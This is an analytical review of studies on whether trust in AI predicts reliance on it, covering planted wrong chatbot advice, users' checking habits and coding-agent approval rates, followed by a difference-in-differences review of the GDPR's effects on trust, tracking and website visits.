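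Participants' accuracy still rose from 62% to 67%, because three quarters of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from about 50% to 46%. The fuller display worked much like an increase in trust, and there is no sign that it made people more discerning, though the drop in rejecting wrong advice could be due to chance when all the groups are compared.

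### A model that is usually wrong

Half of Shaw and Nave's planted answers were right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when nearly all the advice is wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little online text mentions such details, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

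In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and only 6% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers where people would have declined. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

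The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, so their experiments show overreliance but not whether trust predicts it. They note that people may have stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made it seem easier to commit to one, or because a fluent reply removed the feeling of uncertainty. If either of the last two explanations is correct, even people who report little trust in AI could rely on it too much.

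### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. The limit did not lead people with access to the chatbot to consult it more often, or clearly change how often they followed its wrong answers. But those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one when their time was limited. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and only 12% when it was wrong.

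The third experiment combined payment with feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, following right answers about 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 8 points in the control group.

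Participants given payment and feedback still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. They solved 64% of the puzzles without the chatbot but only 46% when it was available and wrong, a loss of about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the control group. Payment and feedback had made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong.

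Two other studies help separate the effects of payment and feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment alone, which made people more careful but didn't show them that the advice was bad. Some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the fourth of the five experiments, these people also saw a reminder of the stakes before every question. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and answered 16% correctly, while people with no money at stake asked on 5.3 and answered 11% correctly. Under the payment rule, those with money at stake would still have lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

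In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Some students, chosen at random, were given the correct answer as feedback after each conversation.

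The adviser's record affected students' reliance on it only if they were told the correct answers. Among students who were told, 67% gave up their right answer if the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who weren't told, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Students' ratings of the advisers did not match how often the advisers persuaded them. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two advisers persuaded them about equally often in the last conversation (89% and 90%). A survey would have picked up some suspicion of the bad adviser, but students were still about as likely to accept its advice.

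Feedback this quick and clear is unusual outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and someone who takes advice about her diet or career may wait years for a result that has many other causes. Showing the sources behind an answer may be more practical. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and discouraged them from accepting the wrong ones.

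### Answering before seeing the advice

Another common proposal is that people should decide for themselves before they look at the AI's suggestion. Shaw recommended this in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) as a way to protect skills and critical thinking. Forming an answer first should give people something to compare with the advice, and some earlier experiments found that it reduced overreliance.

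Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people to predict from grades and personal details whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. An AI adviser was right about 11 and wrong about four. Half of the participants saw its prediction at once, and the others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. Answering first raised the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong prediction by about 60%.

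Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice afterwards. The result is based on only four wrong predictions, in an imagined job where mistakes had no consequences, so it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. It does show that answering first is not a dependable safeguard, though it may still help people keep their skills, which the experiment did not measure.

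Participants again answered the trust questions at the end. Their reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both how often they agreed with the AI and their switch rate, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. Answering first increased overreliance but did not change average trust, so a trust survey would not have detected the increase.

### When deferring makes sense

Following AI may be sensible if it is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system "may be adaptive or even optimal", and their figures support this. Assuming that people used the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, those with access to it in the first experiment would have solved more puzzles on average than those without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about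 69% of the puzzles, but they would have solved 95% by copying every answer. Most of that shortfall would come from people not consulting it.

Always accepting the AI's advice can even produce more right answers than judging each case. The discerning person in the example of 100 disagreements accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. She does better than someone who accepts everything only if the AI is right in fewer than about 78 of the 100. If it is right in 95, she gets about 80 answers right, and the person who accepts everything gets 95.

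But an AI that is right 95% of the time is right less often when a user disagrees with it, and how much less depends on the user. Suppose an expert and the AI answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the expert is right on 90% of them, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 140 questions, and the AI is right on 95 of those, or 68%, so the expert should use her judgement. A novice who is right on only 60% of the questions disagrees with the AI on 410, and the AI is right on 380 of those, or 93%, so he should nearly always accept the AI's answer. The same level of trust can therefore be too high for the expert and too low for the novice.

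Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people in their experiments can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models that the researchers tested on the questions, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these had good reason to expect a chatbot to know more about film costumes than they did. Jones and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since students relied heavily on the adviser from the start and less once feedback exposed its errors.

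Sensible deference doesn't explain everything people did, though. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students learned after each of four conversations that the adviser had been wrong. It still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, about which they were unsure. Because there were only two possible answers, the adviser's record gave them good reason to choose the one it didn't recommend.

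The researchers chose how often the chatbot was wrong in these experiments, so the results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, a chatbot that is wrong half the time misleads them in up to 40 of every 100 consultations, and one that is wrong 5% of the time does so in up to 4. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, but this rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Teams also missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI's help. The 1.7% isn't comparable with the 80%, because it seems to include cases where the AI was right.

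The share of wrong answers that people follow may also be different in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave planted errors at random in puzzles that a careful person could check with simple arithmetic. A chatbot's real errors are more likely to fall on obscure or difficult questions, where users are less able to notice them. Ordinary users can also look elsewhere for an answer and learn over months where a tool tends to fail. People may check less as errors become rarer, which would raise the share of wrong answers they accept even as the total number fell. Marcoccia and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

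## Programmers, chatbot users and searchers: how often people check

Outside the laboratory, people who doubt an answer can look it up, test it or ask someone else. This could explain why surveys show use rising while trust stays low. Distrusting AI is consistent with using it and checking its output, but not with using it unchecked, at least when a mistake would matter. Ordinary surveys of use do not distinguish between the two, although 66% of employees in the 47-country study admitted relying on output they had not evaluated.

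Distrust gives people a reason to check, but so do the stakes and the effort involved. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose a programmer loses an hour to each error she misses. One who thinks 5% of AI output is wrong should spend up to 3 minutes checking each piece, and one who thinks 20% is wrong should spend up to 12. If a test takes one minute, both will run it. If a review takes 8 minutes, only the distrustful programmer will do it. If it takes half an hour, neither will, though the distrustful one may decide to write the code herself. Trust therefore changes how much people check only when checking is neither very quick nor very slow.

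### What programmers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI code fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

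A year later, trust seemed to have recovered completely. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from about a third. But the answer options had changed:

| Trust in AI output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
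| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes everyone except the 12.3% and a few who were unsure or did not use AI. A programmer who trusts output only when she can easily verify it could equally have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. The figure is 23% if we count only those who trust AI for many tasks. The new question is more useful than the old one because it shows that for nearly half of these programmers, trust depends on being able to check the output, but it can't show whether trust has risen. The respondents are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

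Google's DORA research programme, which studies how software teams work, also found heavy use alongside limited trust. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). Google Cloud reports that 90% used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generates, so at least 20% must have been in both groups.

Programmers also seem to prefer using AI for work they can check. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. An experienced programmer can judge familiar code quickly, and a mistake in a live system does more damage.

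### Who reads the code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). An engineer who approves code accepts responsibility for it but may not have read it closely. Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers and concluded that verification had become a bottleneck, which suggests that many teams do check. However, Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it profits if teams believe checking is a problem.

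Direct records would be better, but *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) notes that large-scale evidence on which suggestions developers accept or reject remains limited. Some researchers also treat the acceptance rate as a measure of trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) does not, because acceptance is a behaviour. Measuring trust by acceptance assumes that the two go together, so it cannot test whether they do.

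Checking is equally poor evidence of distrust, since careful programmers test even code they wrote themselves. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users also check answers out of routine, however much they trust the chatbot.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, leave a more detailed record of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked the user to approve each action unless she changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten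 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions could have happened even if total oversight fell, because users who switch approvals off can no longer refuse a bad step when the agent asks and can only interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

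Anthropic says the gradual change in approvals suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it did not ask these users how much they trusted the agent. They may instead have grown tired of the prompts. Programmers who disliked the agent's work may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would raise the share of approving users even if no individual's behavior had changed.

By August 2026 Anthropic had come to doubt that users' approval meant much. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off.

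If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97% of them, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that people click without reading. To tell careful readers from careless ones, researchers have to plant a bad command, much as Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

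The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The decline over a session may be partly because people who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, with a rate this low, a log full of approvals is poor evidence that people checked what they approved.

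The automated check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. Records after that date will contain far fewer human approvals, even if nobody's trust has changed.

### Questioning a chatbot's answers

The largest body of evidence on chatbots comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of 489,283 pairs of messages, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations in two collections, one of conversations people had shared publicly and one of conversations people had agreed to let researchers use.

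A language model sorted the users' replies. About three quarters of the pairs qualified because the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation (for example, "Are you sure?"), as challenging if the user said the answer was wrong or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on without checking or challenging. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying answers.

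A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's checking and challenging labels in a sample. Nobody has measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

A larger gap is that the transcripts contain only what people typed. Someone who confirmed the answer in another tab and then typed "thanks, now do the next one" counts as accepting it, and so does someone who silently decided to ignore it. The transcripts also don't establish whether a check succeeded, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

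The method also leaves out any answer that received no reply, which includes the last answer in many conversations and may be the one the user acted on. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with such an answer, three quarters of those answers could be checked, and nobody questioned any of them in the chat, the rate would fall from 28.7% to about 24%. Conversations with only one question and one answer would lower it further. The publicly shared conversations may raise the rate, since people sometimes share a chat because the chatbot got something wrong. The rate was 30.3% in that collection and 25.2% in the other.

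Users concentrated their questioning in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had questioning rates above 70%. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy, because code that fails often produces an error message straight away. The differences might also come from the kinds of people who ask each type of question.

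Only 1.33% of qualifying answers contained a web address, although software flagged 31.9% as appealing to research, reports, experts or some other authority. In a small audit, only about two thirds of those flags were correct, so the true detections amount to about 21% of answers. Some links may also have appeared on screen but be missing from the saved records. Still, in most of these conversations, users who wanted to check an answer independently probably had to find a source themselves.

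Biswas and Lin's 28.7% figure is evidence that visible checking is common but far from universal. They did not measure trust, so we don't know whether the people who checked were the distrustful ones. A user who corrects a chatbot may trust it in general and happen to know the right answer.

### Clicking past the summary

Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, and people can easily check it by opening a page. The Pew Research Center studied the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, and when it didn't, they clicked one in 15%. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one.

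In a separate Pew survey that August, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, while 46% had little or no trust. If the distrustful group had been checking summaries by opening pages, one would expect more clicks. People clicked on a result or a summary link in at most 9% of visits. Even if the distrustful 46% made 46% of the visits and did all of the clicking, they would have clicked in only about a fifth of their visits.

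The comparison draws on two different samples, and a search without a click doesn't necessarily mean the person relied on the summary. They may have ignored it, searched again or wanted to know something too trivial to check. Searches that produce summaries may also need fewer clicks anyway. But given these figures, most people who distrust the summaries probably don't routinely open a source to check them.

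### Easier to ask

People may also turn to AI because the source they trust more is harder to approach. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students and had them compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more competent than AI, but turned to AI more because they were afraid of looking foolish in front of a person or didn't want to bother one. AI was also available at any hour. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," said one student who called it terrible at maths.

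Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews can show that some students' reliance on AI doesn't match their trust in it, but not how common this is. The researchers also had only the students' own accounts of their habits. The students mainly described whom they ask, which is closer to adoption than to accepting an answer. One said she knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it privately without anyone judging her. If she does check, her heavy use is consistent with her distrust. Making AI more accurate might raise these students' trust without changing how often they use it. They might use it less if a teaching assistant answered anonymous questions, even if they trusted AI as much as before.

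### Trust and records from the same person

Researchers can tell whether distrustful people check more only if they measure both how much each person trusts AI and how that person behaves. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with less trust used the supporting documents more, though the link was modest. Some newer studies measure both trust and behavior in settings closer to ordinary use.

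*The Decision to Verify* (2026) surveyed people about their trust in chatbots and used a browser extension to record which sources they visited while looking for information. Trust was a significant factor in the results, but the study could not explain why some people rely on chatbots more than others. Most people dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension. This is a serious problem for a study of trust, because those who stayed may be less wary of technology than average.

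*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly logged the browser activity of 77 people from two universities while they completed tasks with a chatbot. As in several of the laboratory studies, participants answered questions about trust only afterwards. The sample is also small enough that a correlation weaker than about 0.22 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

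*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found in an online experiment that fuller explanations made software engineers trust an AI code reviewer more. But their trust did not correlate with whether they followed its recommendation to accept or reject a change.

All three studies gave people tasks, so none of them links a person's surveyed trust to records of their everyday use of AI. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) shows how researchers could make that link. Its participants used their right of access under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, donated them and then answered a survey about how often they used chatbots and for what. A similar study that asked about trust first, then collected histories from the period that followed, could test whether people who distrust a chatbot question its answers more often, but it would miss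 anything they looked up outside the chatbot.

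## The GDPR: trust and online activity before and after the law

The EU made the same argument about the internet before it made it about AI. In recital 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it cited the importance of "creating the trust that will allow the digital economy to develop" as a reason for strong rules. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, so researchers have had more than eight years to check whether the rules raised trust and whether people then did more online.

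The GDPR covers almost anything a firm does with information about a person, from storing an address to reading a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a browser. Johnson (2023) sets out the main changes in *Economic research on privacy regulation*. People in the EU can see, correct and delete the data a firm holds on them, or take it to another firm. A firm needs a legal ground for using data, such as a contract or the person's consent. Consent must be a deliberate act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Firms must report data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

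In surveys, most firms said they were not yet compliant when the GDPR took effect. By September 2022, regulators had issued 1,279 publicly known fines, most of them for €10,000 or less. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effects of a law that many firms only partly obeyed.

### Difference-in-differences

Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law covers with the change in a group that it doesn't. Suppose these are average weekly visits, in thousands, to websites inside and outside the EU:

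| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 120 | 124 | +4 |
| Other websites | 100 | 110 | +10 |

EU sites gained 4,000 weekly visits. If they would have gained 10,000 without the law, as the other sites did, the law reduced their visits by 6,000 a week. Neither simple comparison suggests any harm, because visits to EU sites rose and were still higher than visits to the other sites.

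The calculation is only as reliable as that assumption. A recession in Europe alone would look like an effect of the law. The law can also affect the comparison group, because many international firms changed their websites for all users. If the law reduced the other sites' growth by 3, they would have grown by 13 without it, and the true effect on EU sites was −9.

The method can also show that a law worked when a simple comparison would suggest it had failed. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, counted trackers, the pieces of code that record what visitors do. Trackers became more common on all the websites they studied, but they increased less on EU sites, which ended up with about four fewer each, or 15%, than expected from the comparison group. The reduction was largest for trackers that collect and share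 personal data.

### Whether the law raised trust

The best evidence on trust comes from a German survey, published as the dataset *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*. In April 2018, a month before the law applied, 2,095 people said how much they trusted Google, Facebook, the national statistics office and university researchers to protect personal data. The survey was repeated in July and October, and 1,269 people answered all three times. The researchers found no sign that the law had raised trust.

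One possible reason is that people knew little about the GDPR. Across the three rounds, people said they had heard of it in 61% of interviews, but they also showed that they understood its purpose in only about 41%. The researchers tested this explanation with an experiment in the last round. Some people read extracts from the GDPR and others read about airline passengers' rights, and then both groups rated Google or Facebook again. Reading about the law did not raise trust either.

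Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation. People may have doubted that large companies would obey, or the extracts may have reminded them how much data those companies hold. An effect would also have been hard to find in Germany, where firms already considered the data regulators among the strictest in the EU. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and five months may be too short for people to form an opinion of a law. But Johnson cites surveys of Norwegian university students that ran until 2020 and found no increase in awareness of privacy or in the students' sense of control over their data.

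Castro and Chivot (2019), who are critics of the law, went further and concluded that the GDPR had had no impact on consumer trust. They cited survey data that put Europeans' trust in the internet at its lowest in a decade, which is essentially the top row of the table above. This evidence has no comparison group, so it can't show whether trust would have fallen further without the law. In March 2018, for instance, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, which could have damaged trust whatever the EU did. The survey question also covered the internet in general, including much that the GDPR does not regulate, such as false news.

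### Visitors who vanish from the data

Studies of use face a different problem, because the GDPR changed what researchers can see. When a visitor refuses consent, a website's measurement software may stop recording her although she reads the same pages as before:

recorded visits = real visits × share of visits recorded

If a site has 1,000 visits a week and visitors refuse consent in a tenth of them, it records 900. Its records show a 10% fall, but nobody has changed how much they use the site.

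Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried to separate the two. They used records from Adobe's analytics software for 1,084 firms and compared the change around May 2018 with the change at the same firms around May 2017, to allow for the usual summer dip in traffic. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by about 12%.

They then found that page views and revenue per visit had risen among the visits that remained in the data, which suggests that the people who refused consent had been less active than those who accepted. From this they estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused. At the top of that range, refusals alone would explain almost the whole fall. *Balancing act*, Goldberg's policy brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts the loss of recorded revenue at about $9,000 a week for the average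 firm, of which at least $360 was a real loss.

Some of the fall seems to be real. According to the online appendix, recorded page views fell by about 26% among visitors who arrived through display advertisements, but by only about 9% among those who came directly to the site. If the only cause were people refusing consent, and both groups refused equally often, the two figures should be similar. The larger fall suggests that advertisements brought in fewer people once firms had less data for targeting. But visitors who come through advertisements may also refuse consent more often because they don't know the site.

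The estimated size of the fall depends on the comparison. When Goldberg and colleagues used North American visitors as the control group, the smallest estimate for page views was 5.4%. Firms had probably changed their sites for those visitors too, which would hide part of the effect. Another method, which uses a weighted mix of firms' 2017 records as the comparison group, gave a fall of 8.7% in page views and 1.4% in revenue, though the revenue figure could easily be due to chance.

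### Fewer cookies, better customers

Aridor, Che and Salz (2022) studied the missing people in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*. They used records from April to July 2018 from a company that places advertisements on travel websites. They compared sites in Italy, Britain, France, Germany and Spain with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, where holiday seasons are similar and the law did not directly apply. After the GDPR, the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies and 10.7% fewer searches on the European sites. The researchers attribute this to people refusing consent rather than no longer looking for flights.

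However, a fall in cookies can overstate how many people refused consent, because one person can leave several cookies. Suppose 100 shoppers leave 110 cookies because ten of them delete theirs between two visits and are counted twice. If seven of those ten start refusing consent, 14 cookies disappear, a fall of 13%, although only 7% of the shoppers refused. On the other hand, some of the websites had not yet given visitors a real choice, so refusal may have been more common where people could refuse easily.

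The customers who stayed in the data became easier to track. The share of cookies that reappeared in a later week rose by half a percentage point from about 6%, an increase of about 8%. Advertisers also raised their bids by about 12%. Together these changes offset part of the lost business. Clicks on advertisements fell by 13.5%, but the fall in revenue was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

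Bids could have risen without any change in how people shop. Suppose ten people click on an advertisement and four of them buy a ticket, but one of the four deletes her cookies. The advertiser can't connect her purchase to her click, so it sees three sales from ten clicks. If she refuses consent, she no longer sees the advertisement, and the advertiser sees three sales from nine clicks. Each click looks more valuable, so the advertiser is willing to pay more for it. Her refusal also makes the other nine people easier for firms to understand, which helps them if firms use the data to show relevant offers but harms them if firms use it to charge each person as much as they will pay.

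These travellers matter for the trust premise because they could keep using a website without trusting it. A person who distrusts a travel site's partners can refuse their cookies and still book a flight there. By giving distrustful people an easy way to protect themselves, the law may have weakened the link between distrusting a website and avoiding it.

### Whether people visited less

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) is the broadest study of visits. It covers 6,387 popular websites in 24 industries, from July 2017 to December 2019. For each site, the researchers chose comparison sites in the same industry whose traffic had moved most like its own before the law, and used them to estimate how many visits the site would have had without the law.

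| Average effect on websites | Over the first 3 months | Over the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | −4.9% | −10.0% |
| Number of different visitors | −0.8% | −6.6% |
| Sites with a clear loss of visits | 32% | 55% |
| Sites with a clear gain in visits | 18% | 24% |

The decline was larger at websites that were more exposed to the law. The researchers compared each non-EU website's European traffic with its traffic from elsewhere. After three months, European traffic had fallen by 19% relative to other traffic at the sites that depended most on Europeans, with no clear gap at the sites that depended least on them. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various false, earlier start dates for the law, they found no effect.

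The data may still miss some people who refuse consent. They come from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from websites' own records, and Johnson warns that it is unclear how the company handles such visitors. Miller and colleagues checked SimilarWeb's figures against German data that do not depend on consent and found a similar decline, but they accept that their estimate of the decline may be too large. Other studies disagree about its size. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, compared European and American news sites and found fewer page views per user in Europe, but no harm to other measures of traffic, the amount of new content or the sites' survival. Real visits to the average website probably fell somewhat, but it is safer to treat 10% as an upper estimate.

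Annoyance at consent banners seems to explain little of the drop in visits. Visits dipped by only 1% to 2% around the time a site introduced its banner, and the share of people who left after one page hardly changed. The overall loss kept growing for months and was largest seven to nine months after the law took effect, around the time the French regulator fined Google €50 million. If banners had driven people away, the loss should have come at once and faded as people got used to them.

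Miller and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't separate. Websites may have lost the data they needed to attract new visitors through advertising, or news about privacy may have made people more selective. The second would be a problem for the trust premise, which assumes that visible enforcement reassures people. People who hear about a large fine learn that a regulator is at work, but also that a company they use every day broke the rules.

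Other results fit the premise better. Visits fell by 7.3% in industries that handle sensitive data and by 12.4% in other industries, as we would expect if the new rights reassured people where they had the most to lose. But people may also find it harder to give up a bank or a clinic than an entertainment site. Nearly a quarter of websites gained visits, perhaps because people moved to sites they trusted more.

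These findings don't rule out an effect of trust on use. The German survey suggests that the law didn't raise trust, so there may have been no increase to have an effect. Even if trust had risen, other effects could have hidden the benefit. For example, if greater confidence increased visits by 2% and weaker advertising reduced them by 8%, a study would find a fall of about 6%. On the evidence so far, the GDPR's rules as a package did not increase online activity.

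### Fewer apps and less stored data

Use also depends on which products are available, and several studies found that the GDPR reduced the supply of digital products. Janssen and co-authors, whose work Johnson reviews, found that fewer new apps entered Google's app store after the law took effect and that more apps left it. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any benefit from greater privacy, according to their abstract in The Living Library's *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*. But the underlying data compare the app store before and after the law without a comparison group that the law didn't cover, so other changes in the market in 2018 could have contributed to the results.

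Investors also became more cautious. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States. The drop was largest for young firms and those that sold to consumers or relied on data. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because investors could have moved money from the EU to the United States. If each had 100 deals and investors shifted ten from the EU to the United States, the EU would have 20 fewer deals than the United States but would have lost only ten.

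Demirer and co-authors examined how much data firms kept on Microsoft's cloud service. In the law's second year, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than one would expect from similar American firms. They estimate that the law raised the cost of storing data as much as a 20% tax would. The GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, so the 26% drop in storage is some of the best evidence that the law worked, though a start-up that needs the data would count it as a loss.

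Most of the research measures the GDPR's costs to firms, which can make the law look worse than it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Frey and Presidente's finding that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales. It also notes that such studies find no privacy benefit because firms' accounts don't measure it. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, adds that most of the studies concern online advertising and other digital businesses that depend on personal data, so their results can't be applied to manufacturers or traditional services. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in defending it, but its point is sound, because a furniture maker with a list of customers has much less to change than an advertising network.

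### The privacy paradox

Many economists doubt that people care about privacy as much as they say. If people did, one would expect a law that protects privacy to win their trust. The privacy paradox is the gap between people's strong stated concern for privacy and their willingness to give up personal information for very little. Aridor and colleagues cite several studies as evidence for it, including a 2017 study by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, who ran a field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They offered some students free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students more willing to hand over the addresses, regardless of how concerned about privacy they had said they were.

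One objection is that such a choice shows very little about what people value. The students were giving away their friends' addresses, so most of the harm, if any, would fall on somebody else. Even if a student gave away her own address for a $10 pizza, she would show only that she values keeping that one address secret at less than $10. Suppose she values it at 50 cents and faces 200 similar requests a year. Protection from all of them would be worth $100 a year to her, so she could sincerely support a privacy law while accepting every such offer. She may also think that companies already have the address, or she may not know what they might do with it.

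This objection goes too far if it is used to explain away every choice that conflicts with people's stated concern, because that concern then predicts nothing. A better test is to make protection easy and see who takes it. The GDPR did this on a large scale, and Aridor and colleagues interpret the missing cookies as a sign that a significant number of people value privacy when protecting it takes only a click. Most people still accepted, but the shares who accept and refuse depend heavily on how a website designs its banner, so neither is a clean measure of preference.

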